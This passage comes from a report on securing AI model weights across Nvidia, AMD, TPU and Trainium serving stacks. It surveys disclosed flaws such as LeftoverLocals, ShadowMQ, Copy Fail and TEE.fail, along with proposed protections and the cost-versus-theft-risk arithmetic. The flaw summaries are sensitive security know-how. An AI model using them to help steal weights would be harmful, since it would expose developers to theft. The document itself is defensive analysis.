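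AMD's best-known GPU flaw was published in January 2024. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* showed that on some GPUs one program could read data that another had left in local memory, a small, fast store inside the chip. The security firm tested 11 devices from seven companies and found the flaw on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm hardware, but not on the Nvidia GPUs it tested.

In the demonstration, an attacker sharing a consumer AMD card could reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. Each time the model ran, the attacker could also collect about 80 MB of weights, roughly 2% of this small model. That was enough to identify an open-weight model but far too little to copy a secret one. A developer that doesn't share its GPUs does not face this attack.

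The slow repair is more relevant to large developers. AMD acknowledged the report in September 2023. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, an update for the MI300X followed in May 2024, but one of the updates for the older MI210 didn't come until June 2025, 21 months after the report. The fix is a new operating mode that prevents programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears the GPU's registers between programs. This mode can slow down shared GPUs, so AMD leaves it off by default and an administrator has to turn it on. A developer that adds a chip family also depends on how quickly that supplier issues patches.

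AMD has since disclosed other leaks. One exposed data left in a GPU's main memory, where the weights sit, but AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* states that products using ROCm are probably unaffected. That would include the Instinct GPUs. In August 2025, AMD published a batch of flaws that affected Instinct GPUs (AMD, 2025). One, with a severity score of only 2.8, could reveal leftover data from the driver for a protected area.

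### One mistake in six serving programs

In 2024 the security company Oligo examined Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models. The program accepted network messages in a format that can carry runnable code, and it did not check who sent them. An attacker who could reach that connection could run code on the server and copy the model.

Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve. Programmers had copied whole files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ, and The Hacker News (2025) reported it in November.

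Meta fixed its version of the flaw in October 2024, vLLM and Nvidia fixed theirs in May 2025, and Modular followed in June. At the time of Oligo's report, SGLang's fix was incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none. vLLM's flaw was in an older engine. The project fixed it by making a newer engine the default, so a developer that deliberately kept the old one could have stayed vulnerable after updating.

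Oligo found thousands of connections of this type open to the internet, some clearly on production inference servers. A careful developer would have kept them on an internal network, which blocks outsiders but not an attacker who has already broken into another machine on that network.

The same kind of mistake appeared again in SGLang in 2026. Orca Security reported three flaws, two of which let an attacker without an account run code on the server. They affected servers that exposed either of two features to the network. One of these features processes prompts on one set of machines and generates answers on another. A developer that uses it to save money has more internal connections to secure.

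Attacks on a vLLM flaw disclosed on 2 February 2026 were harder to block with network rules because they could arrive as ordinary customer requests. According to Intelligibberish's *Critical vLLM Vulnerability Lets Attackers Take Over AI Servers* (2026), an attacker could take over a server by sending it a link to a malicious video. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 and affected versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0 when they served models that accept video. uinat (2026) reported that version 0.14.1 fixed it.

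A developer that writes a private serving engine, as Anthropic did for Trainium, avoids flaws in vLLM's code. But outside researchers can't examine a private engine, so the developer's own staff have to find any flaws in it.

### Flaws in the host's software

In April 2026 Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, disclosed a Linux flaw called Copy Fail. The flaw had been in most versions of Linux since 2017, and it let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. It also let a program in a container break out. Lee used AI-assisted analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, credits Theori's AI system, Xint Code, with finding the flaw in about an hour from a single prompt.

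AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) lists its ready-made disk images for Trainium servers among the affected products. The flaw was in Linux, which servers for other accelerators also run. By 13 May, AWS had released corrected images for Copy Fail and for a variant called DirtyFrag. Running servers stayed vulnerable until customers replaced them with new ones started from those images.

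Bugcrowd recommended patching Copy Fail within 24 hours where untrusted users could reach the flaw. On SageMaker, Amazon's managed machine-learning service, new inference servers were due to include the fix only after 15 May, more than two weeks after the disclosure. Developers using a managed service have to wait for the operator to apply the fix, although they can sometimes block the vulnerable feature in the meantime.

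Copy Fail requires some existing access to the machine, so an outsider would first have to exploit another flaw, such as the one in vLLM. An attacker who controls the serving program may not need Copy Fail, or control of the rest of the host, to steal the weights, because that program can already read them.

Two other disclosures in 2026 concerned how providers keep customers apart and how they show that a machine is safe. In August, Google Cloud (2026) announced a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, on both Intel and AMD processors. Google Cloud also gave a high severity rating to a flaw in the published sample code for TPM 2.0, a standard for security chips that sign reports, called attestations, about a machine's software. TheNote's *VU#431093*, a copy of a notice from the coordination centre CERT/CC, warned that an attacker with privileged access to the machine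 could produce false attestations. Manufacturers have issued updates. Trainium customers rely on a virtual TPM for attestation, so they should ask AWS whether it used the affected code.

### Attacks on memory

TEE.fail, an attack disclosed in October 2025, requires physical access to a server. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that reads the traffic between a CPU and its memory. The researchers built it for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They used it to extract a secret key that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine, and could then sign false attestation reports.

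The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check by presenting an attestation report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, while their work ran without protection. A key broker that trusted these reports could have given an unprotected machine the key to the weights. A false report from the CPU was enough to hide the substitution, so they did not need to break into the GPU.

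TEE.fail therefore counts as a host flaw, even though it affects a GPU's protection. Intel (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The attack also extracted signing keys from protected virtual machines on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protection, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix.

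Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only individual CPUs known to be in secure buildings. That would block an attacker who bought a server and extracted its key at home, but not a dishonest operator who already controls approved machines. The risk from TEE.fail therefore depends more on who runs the building than on which accelerator is inside.

Rowhammer is an attack in which repeated access to one part of memory changes bits nearby. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes using it to gain extra privileges on GPUs. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has a similar weakness, the problem could affect more than one chip family, because all four use HBM from the same three manufacturers.

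### Flaws in the operators' tools

Some flaws are in the cloud operator's software and don't depend on the chip. *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, June 2026) describes one in the software that customers use to upload models to Google's Vertex AI. An attacker with no access to the customer's project could hijack the upload and run code inside Google's serving system. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found the flaw and saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Google fixed it in version 1.148.0 of the software.

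A month earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) disclosed two flaws in how SageMaker's tools check that nobody has altered a model's files. The flaws would have affected developers who used these tools whether they deployed on Nvidia GPUs or Trainium.

### Counting the stacks

The table gives estimates of how many of a developer's four stacks, one for each chip family, each flaw could have reached before the developer installed a fix. The estimates are for a developer that serves its model with vLLM on Linux hosts and uses confidential computing wherever an operator offers it.

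| Flaw | Disclosed | Belongs to | Stacks reached | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | January 2024 | Family (AMD) | 1, if it shares GPUs | Updates from May 2024, off by default |
| NVIDIAScape | July 2025 | Family (Nvidia) | 1 | Toolkit 1.17.8 |
| Triton flaws | August 2025 | Family (Nvidia) | 0, or 1 if it also uses Triton | Version 25.07 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Host | 1 or 2 | None planned |
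| ShadowMQ | November 2025 | Shared software | Up to 4 | New vLLM engine, May 2025 |
| vLLM video flaw | February 2026 | Shared software | Up to 4 | Version 0.14.1 |
| Copy Fail | April 2026 | Host | Up to 4 | New Linux kernels |
| Vertex AI flaw | June 2026 | Operator (Google) | 1, if it uploads through Vertex AI | Version 1.148.0 |

"Up to" is needed because the flaws also depended on settings. The video flaw, for example, affected only models that accept video. TEE.fail would reach the Nvidia stack, and also the AMD stack if that stack relied on a protected CPU. Google's customers cannot combine a protected CPU with TPUs, and Trainium's attestation comes from Amazon's own Nitro system.

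LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from several companies, but AMD's was the only one of the four chip families affected. A developer choosing server chips can therefore treat it as an AMD flaw.

With only the Nvidia stack, the developer would already have been exposed to ShadowMQ, the video flaw and Copy Fail. Adding the other three stacks would have exposed it to few other flaws from this list, and those needed special circumstances, such as sharing a GPU. Most of the extra work would have been installing and testing the same fixes on four stacks.

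This supports the view that new stacks mainly repeat old weaknesses, but only for a developer that uses the same serving software everywhere. A developer that ran TensorRT-LLM on Nvidia, vLLM on AMD and private engines on the other chips would have more separate code to check. ShadowMQ also shows that programs with different names can contain the same mistake.

### Why the number of published flaws is a poor guide

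CVE counts are an unreliable way to compare chip families because the totals can change severalfold depending on how researchers and companies assign the numbers. Wiz's attack on Triton used three numbered flaws, while BeyondMachines listed 17 in the same round of fixes. Oligo listed four numbers for ShadowMQ, although it found the pattern in six programs and a single coding habit caused it.

Counts by year can also mislead. AMD's August 2025 disclosures included flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 and 2023. Counting by CVE year would put these flaws in the wrong period, but counting by disclosure date would make software written in 2025 look worse than it was.

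Severity scores do not measure how easily a thief could get the weights of a particular model. The Hacker News gave two scores for the flaw in Meta's software, 6.3 and 9.3. One of the three Triton flaws scored only 5.9, yet it was part of a chain that could end in a complete takeover.

Operators can also fix their own systems without customers having to act. Google, for example, planned to install the TPM fix during routine maintenance. It published that flaw, which affected many companies, but an operator has less reason to announce a flaw that existed only in its own data centers.

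### Few published flaws in Trainium and TPUs

None of the flaws described above is specific to Neuron or to Google's data center TPUs. This is weak evidence that those systems are safer, because outsiders have had much less opportunity to study them than Nvidia's. Anyone can buy an Nvidia GPU and take it apart, but Amazon doesn't sell Trainium, and Google only began delivering TPU systems to customers in 2026.

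Researchers also look for flaws where they would affect the most users. Wiz said it was interested in the Container Toolkit because Nvidia is central to AI. This attention can make a product safer over time. Trail of Bits suggested that the Nvidia GPUs it tested may have been unaffected by LeftoverLocals because earlier researchers had already exposed memory leaks on Nvidia hardware.

More testing can raise a chip family's count of published flaws while leaving it with fewer unfixed ones. Suppose two chip families each start with 100 serious flaws, and outsiders find and report 30 in one and 3 in the other. If the suppliers fix every reported flaw, the first family has ten times as many published flaws but only 70 left, compared with 97 in the second.

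Outsiders who have examined Google's and Amazon's accelerator products have found flaws. CertiK's *AI Security Must Go Beyond the Model* describes two in Google's EdgeTPU, one high in severity and one critical, which could have let an attacker run unauthorised operations on the chip or read its data. Google included both in its June 2026 security bulletin. The EdgeTPU is a small chip for Android devices, so these flaws are weak evidence about the TPUs that serve large models. Amazon credited an outside researcher with helping on a flaw in its tools for FPGAs, which are chips that customers can reconfigure (AWS (2026)).

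NCC Group, an invited reviewer, found attestation flaws in Google's TPU-based Private AI Compute that could interrupt the service, according to OffSeq's *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'*. It also found a timing leak that could in theory help identify users. The flaws were in the system around the data center TPU and did not expose model weights.

A test that finds no leak is also limited evidence. Trail of Bits found no leak on the Imagination GPU it tested, but Google then found one on other Imagination devices. Similarly, a result for one generation of Trainium or TPU might not hold for the next.

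The less common chips may attract fewer attacks, because ordinary criminals prefer methods that work against many victims and few companies run their own models on Trainium. But a state that wants Claude's weights has good reason to study a chip that Anthropic uses by the million. Amazon and Google also test their own products, but a customer can't tell from a short list of published flaws how thorough that testing was.

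AI could narrow this gap in testing. An AI system took about an hour to find Copy Fail, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for about nine years in some of the world's most widely studied software. Developers can use similar tools to look for flaws in Neuron and Google's TPU runtime before trusting that software with weights, but attackers who obtain the software can search it too. A developer adding Trainium or TPUs should therefore pay for its own review, including tests on the exact hardware it will use, and should expect the number of known flaws to rise as more people look.

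## Proposals for protecting weights, tested on mixed hardware

AI developers and security researchers have proposed many ways to protect weights even when part of a serving stack has a flaw. For a developer with a mixed fleet, the cost of each measure depends on whether engineers can build it once or must rebuild it for every chip family, operator or building.

### RAND's levels and advice

The five security levels (SL1 to SL5) come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published at RAND in 2024. The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and SL3 organised crime groups and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations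 of the most capable states. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a co-leader of a group working on SL5 guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, harden the interfaces that give access to them, and use confidential computing. A popular model is hard to confine to a few systems. Amazon alone may host tens of thousands of copies of Claude, each readable while it runs. Developers can still reduce the number of copies that aren't used to serve requests, such as old checkpoints, converted files and build caches. Supporting a new chip family tends to create more of these.

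A single customer-facing API can sit in front of every stack and return only text, so engineers can do that part of the interface work once. But each toolchain has its own debugging tools, such as Neuron's function for copying buffers from the chip to the host, and engineers have to restrict these separately for each chip family.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND also set conditions for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5. The protected area must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created and kept inside it, and the code must be audited and signed. Even Nvidia's confidential computing does not meet the first condition.

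### What the SL5 standard asks of a chip

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It published a first draft of its requirements in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to protect against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

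The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. The network contains Weight Enclaves, isolated areas that hold the readable weights and run only tested, signed code. Each enclave must fit in one building. The design is mainly for a developer whose AI does most of its own research, so the network has no public-facing parts. A service such as ChatGPT or Claude could not run there in its present form, although some of the controls would help such a service too.

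Many of the physical controls do not depend on the chip. They include entry traps, a rule that two authorised people must always be present, and racks that block radio signals. Two chip families in the same building could share most of them. But Anthropic's chips are spread across many operators' buildings, and each operator would have to vet its own staff and rebuild its own entrances.

The standard also lists features that developers should require in contracts for accelerators:

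- a built-in identity key and attestation
- memory that the chip itself can close to the host
- encrypted links between chips
- checks on firmware and on every program the chip runs
- protection against physical tampering

Chip designers have to include these features before manufacture, so a developer has to negotiate with each designer years in advance. Four chip families require four sets of negotiations and four sets of acceptance tests. A mixed fleet may also help, because a developer that can move its orders elsewhere has more influence over a designer's security plans, as well as its prices.

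Thiergart and colleagues find gaps even in Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which rely on the host CPU's protected area to isolate memory and verify code. They also warn that a malicious host could leak weights by combining approved operations. For example, one kernel might copy a table of numbers and another might send out a finished answer. Each is harmless alone, but the host could run them in an order that puts weights into the answer.

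The standard suggests two remedies. Firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or engineers could merge many operations into a few large kernels and verify those. Either way, engineers would have to repeat the work for each chip family, because firmware and kernels differ. The standard doesn't compare how hard this would be on each family, but TPUs may have an advantage because the XLA compiler already merges a whole step of the model into one program. Engineers would still have to verify that program.

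RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes further, with a design for serving models at SL5. The data centers would have strict internal partitions, links that physically carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND says developers could build them with proven technology. But because the software is fixed and connections are limited, it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Fixed software would also be a poor fit for a mixed fleet, because engineers keep changing kernels and moving traffic between chips.

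Standards for ordinary commercial services are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) sets out a draft threat analysis for the US standards institute NIST. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) also includes a RAND standard for SL3, which may be more useful in the near term to a developer with public services on several clouds.

### Two suppliers in series or side by side

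Security engineers often recommend using equipment from different suppliers, which might seem to favour a mixed fleet. The SL5 standard, for example, follows the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two" and requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between buildings. Data passes through both devices, so an attacker has to defeat both to read it.

Each chip family in a mixed fleet usually holds a full set of weights, so an attacker has to defeat only one. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each of two systems, and the chances are independent. If the attacker has to defeat both, the probability of success is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If defeating either one is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

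Apple's rule that attestation must rest on hardware from two independent vendors is an example of diversity in series. A developer could in theory do something similar with the weights by putting half of a model's layers on each of two chip families. But every token would then have to cross between them, which would slow the service, and a failure in either family would stop it.

Thiergart and colleagues also recommend having several suppliers for critical components so that work can continue if one fails. A mixed fleet provides this backup, which makes the service more reliable but doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

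### Limits on outbound data

Weights are unusual secrets because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points out that a spy can memorise an idea or a password but not a terabyte of numbers. The SL5 standard takes advantage of this size by putting a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, and the limit works even if nobody notices the theft.

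The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the permitted rate. For 1 TB at 1 megabyte per second:

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

The same theft would take 80 seconds over an ordinary data center link of 100 gigabits per second. A thief could cut the 11.6 days to 5.8 by rounding 8-bit weights to 4 bits before sending them. If customers' answers already used 90% of the limit, the thief would need about 116 days to send the full terabyte, or would have to take capacity from the answers, which customers might notice.

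At about 4 bytes per token, a limit of 1 MB per second allows 250,000 tokens per second. A large public service needs much more. If each 16-chip server produces 5,000 output tokens per second, or 20 KB of text, a site with 6,250 such servers has to send out 125 MB per second. At that rate, sending a terabyte takes only 2.2 hours.

A public service would therefore need limits on individual servers or small groups as well as on the whole site. At 20 KB per second, one compromised server would need about 19 months to send out 1 TB. But a thief who controlled all 6,250 servers could take a different piece from each and again finish in 2.2 hours. The limits work best when other barriers keep an attacker from spreading between servers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires the model to be much larger than the output the service has to send. They have not yet chosen specific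 limits.

A mixed fleet raises the same problem across sites. A developer with nine sites, each limited to 1 MB per second, has a combined limit of 9 MB per second. An attacker who broke into all nine sites, perhaps through the software that assigns work to them, could take the weights in about 31 hours. The developer can prevent this by setting one limit for the whole fleet and dividing it among the sites.

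Limits on outbound data carry over between chip families much better than attestation does. A limiter counts the bytes that leave, regardless of which chip produced them, while attestation depends on each manufacturer's keys, certificates and firmware values. A developer that adds Trainium can copy the outbound data rules from its Nvidia sites but has to write new attestation checks.

Engineers have to adapt the boundary to the hardware. Chips that share a model exchange huge amounts of data, so all of them have to be inside the same boundary. That could mean one server with eight Nvidia GPUs, or four Trainium2 servers in an UltraServer. If one group of machines processes prompts and another generates answers, both have to be inside it too.

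An operator that controls the building can also get around the limit by removing the limiter or carrying out a disk, so a developer that rents its chips still has to trust the operator. The limit doesn't cover encrypted weights in cloud storage. If an attacker has already copied them, only the key has to leave the protected machines, and a typical 32-byte key takes 32 microseconds to send at 1 MB per second. Limits on outbound data therefore need strong protection for keys as well, such as the hardware key store that the SL5 standard requires in each accelerator.

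### Where to keep the keys

A 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes three places to put the key management system (KMS). It doesn't compare them for a mixed fleet, so the middle column is an inference from the paper's descriptions.

| Location of the KMS | What a mixed fleet has to repeat | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud operator's own service | Keys and policies at each operator | A hijacked cloud account, or the operator, can change the policy |
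| A server the developer controls | Only the checks for each type of attestation report | Needs an outside network connection and difficult custom engineering |
| Inside the protected area with the model | A KMS in each stack | Hard to store keys when the protected area has no permanent storage |

According to the paper, RAND's top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, effectively require a key management service (KMS) inside the protected area. A KMS placed there is the hardest kind to share between hardware stacks, so a developer with a mixed fleet may have to choose between one well-guarded KMS for all its chips and the design that best fits those levels.

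The paper also suggests keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs to load a very dangerous model. This could work for a few machines that run for months, but not for a fleet the size of Anthropic's. If 31,000 copies each reloaded once a month, a key request would arrive about every 84 seconds.

The paper also warns that attackers can start an old version of the protected software that has a known flaw, and the KMS will give it the key if that version is still on the approved list. This matters more as the number of stacks grows, because a developer that updates nine stacks every month approves 108 versions a year and has to remove each one when it goes out of use.

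The same two companies recommend a general-purpose program that loads any model, so that engineers do not have to review and approve a new program for each one. This is easiest with software that reads a standard weight file. On TPUs and Trainium, the compiled program reveals the model's design, so the developer would have to encrypt that program and load it along with the weights. Even with this extra step, five models on six stacks would need six approved loaders rather than 30 programs.

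### OpenAI's call for trusted accelerators

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for accelerators that can prove they are genuine and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach the chip. Developers could also encrypt a model so that only particular GPUs could decrypt it. A thief who stole the file and bought the same type of GPU would then still be unable to decrypt the model.

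A developer could encrypt the model file once and then encrypt the file's short key for each approved chip, rather than make a separate encrypted copy of the model for every chip. But this works only on chips that have their own identity keys and a way to use them, so adding a chip family without these features would bring back the problem OpenAI wanted to solve.

OpenAI has more influence over chip design than in 2024, because it now designs the Jalapeño chip and buys from several other companies. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators and for switches that can stop AI clusters in real time. OpenAI has also advertised for a hardware security architect, whose duties include getting partners to meet its trusted computing and cryptographic requirements.

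In August 2026 OpenAI announced stronger weight protection and encryption for its more capable models, and it released GPT-6 Astra with stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encrypting a checkpoint protects the stored file whichever chip later runs the model, but not the weights once a server has decrypted them. The four chip families differ in how they protect decrypted weights.

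### Which measures each family supports

The table rates what an outside developer could use in December 2026 on the best-protected hardware in each family. "Partly" means the feature is new, limited or available only to the operator. "Not documented" means the supplier has not publicly described the feature for outside customers, though it may exist.

| Measure | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU | Trainium | Work repeats for each |
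|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weight files in storage | Available | Available | Available | Available | Operator |
| Attestation of the host's software | Available | Available | Partly | Available | Stack |
| Attestation signed by the accelerator | Available | Partly | Partly | Not documented | Family |
| Encryption from host to accelerator | Available | Partly | Not documented | Not documented | Family |
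| Encryption between accelerators | Available | Partly | Not documented | Not documented | Family |
| Isolation that does not rely on the host | Partly | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Family |
| Hardware limit on outbound data | Any chip | Any chip | Any chip | Any chip | Site |

AMD's "partly" ratings reflect features announced for the MI455X, and Google's reflect checks that it makes only for its own services.

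The measures that a developer has to repeat for each chip family are also the ones that vary most between families. A developer that sets its security policy at a level all four families can meet gives up protections it already has on Nvidia GPUs. It can keep those protections by setting the policy at Nvidia's level, but then it cannot put its most sensitive weights on Trainium or rented TPUs.

### Ways to keep the work from multiplying

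A developer could keep its most capable models on one or two chip families and use the others for smaller or older models. The SL5 standard similarly requires Weight Enclaves only for models above a capability threshold and lets other models run outside them. Applying the same idea to chip families is an inference from the standard. Google comes close to this in practice because it serves Gemini mainly on TPUs. OpenAI's first announced model on Cerebras was small, though OpenAI chose Cerebras for speed.

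If Anthropic kept its best model to two of the six stacks it probably uses now, only those two would need the strictest protection. Once a better model replaced it, a theft would do less harm, and Anthropic could move the older model to other chips. But customers often want the newest model most, so Anthropic would lose much of the extra capacity that led it to use several chip families.

A single key-release service for all stacks would avoid much of the repeated work on policies, logs and approvals. This matches the second location that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. A new open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, could make this approach easier. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released it in September, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). A developer uses it to sign a list of conditions, and a key broker releases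 the key only to a machine that proves it meets them. The developer can later withdraw access.

OPAQUE says it ran the process on an Nvidia H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. These are the easier cases, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware signs its own attestation reports. A TPU or Trainium server would need an extra check based on whatever evidence its operator provides. The public demonstration is weaker evidence than OPAQUE's own test, because it runs on an ordinary computer with made-up reports and its 91 checks do not cover the GPU's signatures. The broker also cannot detect whether an attacker has already extracted a signing key from the hardware, which TEE.fail showed is possible.

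A shared service also concentrates risk. An attacker who controlled it could approve malicious software on every stack, and an outage would stop every stack from starting new copies. The SL5 standard recommends that two people approve sensitive actions involving weights or keys, and a shared key service would be a good place to apply that rule. Each chip family could also have its own encryption key, so that a leaked key would decrypt only the files converted for that family.

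A company could convert weights for different chips entirely inside a protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose finishing a model's training in such an environment and encrypting the weights before they leave it. Converting weights between chip families there would extend their proposal. One program on a protected CPU could round, rearrange and split the weights for all four families, so engineers and build servers would never handle readable weights.

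Four converted 8-bit versions of a 1 TB model total 4 TB, which would take 46 days to send at a limit of 1 MB per second. The SL5 standard's solution for large transfers is to carry encrypted disks between buildings. A developer could instead deliver one encrypted file to each site and convert it in protected memory there. This would reduce the number of stored versions but slow every start.

Engineers would still have to check the converted model's answers on the chips that will serve it. During those tests on Trainium and rented TPUs, the developer would rely on Amazon's or Google's internal controls.

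## Savings against added risk: a worked comparison

A second stack makes a complete outage less likely, because both stacks would have to fail at the same time. It also makes theft of the weights more likely, because a thief has to break into only one of them.

Suppose each stack is out of action 1% of the time, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing the weights from it. If trouble on one stack has no connection with trouble on the other, the results are:

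| | One stack | Two stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Time with no service at all | 88 hours a year | 53 minutes a year |
| Chance of theft in a year | 1% | 2% |

An outage ends when engineers repair the fault, but a developer can't get a stolen model back.

The developer also needs spare capacity to benefit fully from the second stack. If each stack carries half the traffic and has no room for more, the developer must still turn away half its customers when one fails. A stack that serves even 5% of requests needs a complete set of weights, so the theft risk doesn't depend on traffic in this way.

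### The risk with one stack, four or nine

Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least one theft in a year from *n* stacks is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For a developer with one stack in each of the four chip families, that is 3.9%. The 1% annual chance of theft per stack is an assumption, and there is too little public evidence on weight theft to estimate it.

Treating the stacks as unconnected exaggerates the risk, because several of the worst published flaws, such as Copy Fail, could have reached all four. Suppose instead that half of each stack's 1% comes from weaknesses that all the stacks share, such as a flaw in Linux or a hijacked administrator account. The developer then faces five separate chances of 0.5%, one for the shared weaknesses and one for each stack:

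1 − 0.995^5 = 2.5%

Each new stack now adds about half a percentage point instead of a full one.

The right share for common weaknesses could be higher or lower than half. Using the same serving software everywhere raises it. Using many operators lowers it, because a dishonest technician in one company's building threatens only the machines there. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic promised in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to withstand corporate espionage teams at the companies that host its weights, and probably can't. That is the author's judgement and not evidence of a break-in, but every new operator adds another group of insiders.

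Applied to the three developers, the two versions of the formula give these yearly risks:

| Case | Stacks | Half the risk shared | No risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only on TPUs in Google's own buildings | 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The same, plus Nvidia GPUs rented from SpaceX | 2 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| OpenAI, counting one stack each for Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras | 3 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Anthropic, stacks probably in use | 6 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
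| Anthropic, including planned stacks | 9 | 4.9% | 8.6% |

These figures depend only on the number of stacks, because each stack is assumed to carry the same 1% risk. A well-defended company with six stacks could be safer than a careless one with a single stack. The first row also simplifies Google's position, since Google also offers Gemini on Nvidia systems in customers' data centers.

Anthropic's extra stacks gave it capacity at short notice. Google added the fewest stacks but ran short of chips. If OpenAI won better terms from Nvidia just by testing TPUs, it would have done so with almost no added risk of weight theft.

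### What a developer saves by moving part of its inference

The savings estimate starts from Anthropic's computing costs, which Forlini reported as $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. The example is a hypothetical developer with the same bill that runs all its inference on one stack and is considering moving some of it to another chip family.

| Input | Value | Basis |
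|---|---|---|
| Yearly computing cost | $22.4 billion | Anthropic's second quarter × 4 |
| Share spent on inference | 50% | Assumption |
| Share of inference that moves | 40% | Assumption |
| Saving on the work that moves | 25% | Assumption, within the range of the published TPU tests |
| Porting, operating and hardening the new stack | $200 million a year | Assumption |
| Developer's loss if a thief takes the weights | $50 billion | Assumption |

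The calculation has four steps:

1. Inference costs $22.4 billion × 50% = $11.2 billion a year.
2. The part that moves costs $11.2 billion × 40% = $4.48 billion.
3. The new chips save $4.48 billion × 25% = $1.12 billion.
4. After the $200 million for the new stack, $920 million is left.

If a theft would cost $50 billion, each percentage point added to the yearly chance of theft costs an average of $500 million a year. The move therefore breaks even if it raises that chance by 1.8 percentage points ($920 million ÷ $50 billion).

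Under the earlier assumptions, adding one new stack raises the yearly chance of theft by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. This increases the average loss from theft by $250 million to $500 million a year, so the developer still comes out $420 million to $670 million ahead.

The developer does worse if it spreads the same work over three new stacks. The saving is still $1.12 billion, but the stacks cost $600 million to port, operate and harden. Going from one stack to four also adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk if half of the risk is shared between stacks, which costs another $740 million. Overall, the developer loses about $220 million a year.

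Each new stack therefore needs to handle enough inference to pay for itself. At half a percentage point of added risk, a stack costs $450 million a year, made up of $250 million in average losses and $200 million in other expenses. If the new chips save 25%, the stack has to take over at least $1.8 billion of inference a year to break even. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference would save only $100 million by moving 40% of it, which is less than the $200 million in other expenses alone.

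### Checking the inputs against Anthropic's filings

Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its total computing expense was $8.945 billion, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), so serving customers accounted for about 27%. Inference as a whole takes a larger share, because researchers also run models to test them and to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning scores. Some of this research is closely tied to training and may be harder to move.

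The yearly bill, on the other hand, is out of date. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile. That is $39.5 billion a year. The following table shows how these two changes affect the result, with every other input as before:

| Yearly computing cost | Inference share | Gross saving | Added risk at which the move breaks even |
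|---|---|---|---|
| $22.4 billion | 50% | $1.12 billion | 1.8 points |
| $22.4 billion | 27% | $0.60 billion | 0.8 points |
| $39.5 billion | 27% | $1.07 billion | 1.7 points |
| $39.5 billion | 50% | $1.97 billion | 3.5 points |

The two corrections nearly cancel. With both in place, the move breaks even at 1.7 points instead of 1.8.

Long contracts are a bigger problem for the estimate. A developer that moves work off chips it has already promised to pay for saves nothing until the contract ends. It can save sooner only by sending new work to the cheaper chips or by choosing them before it signs.

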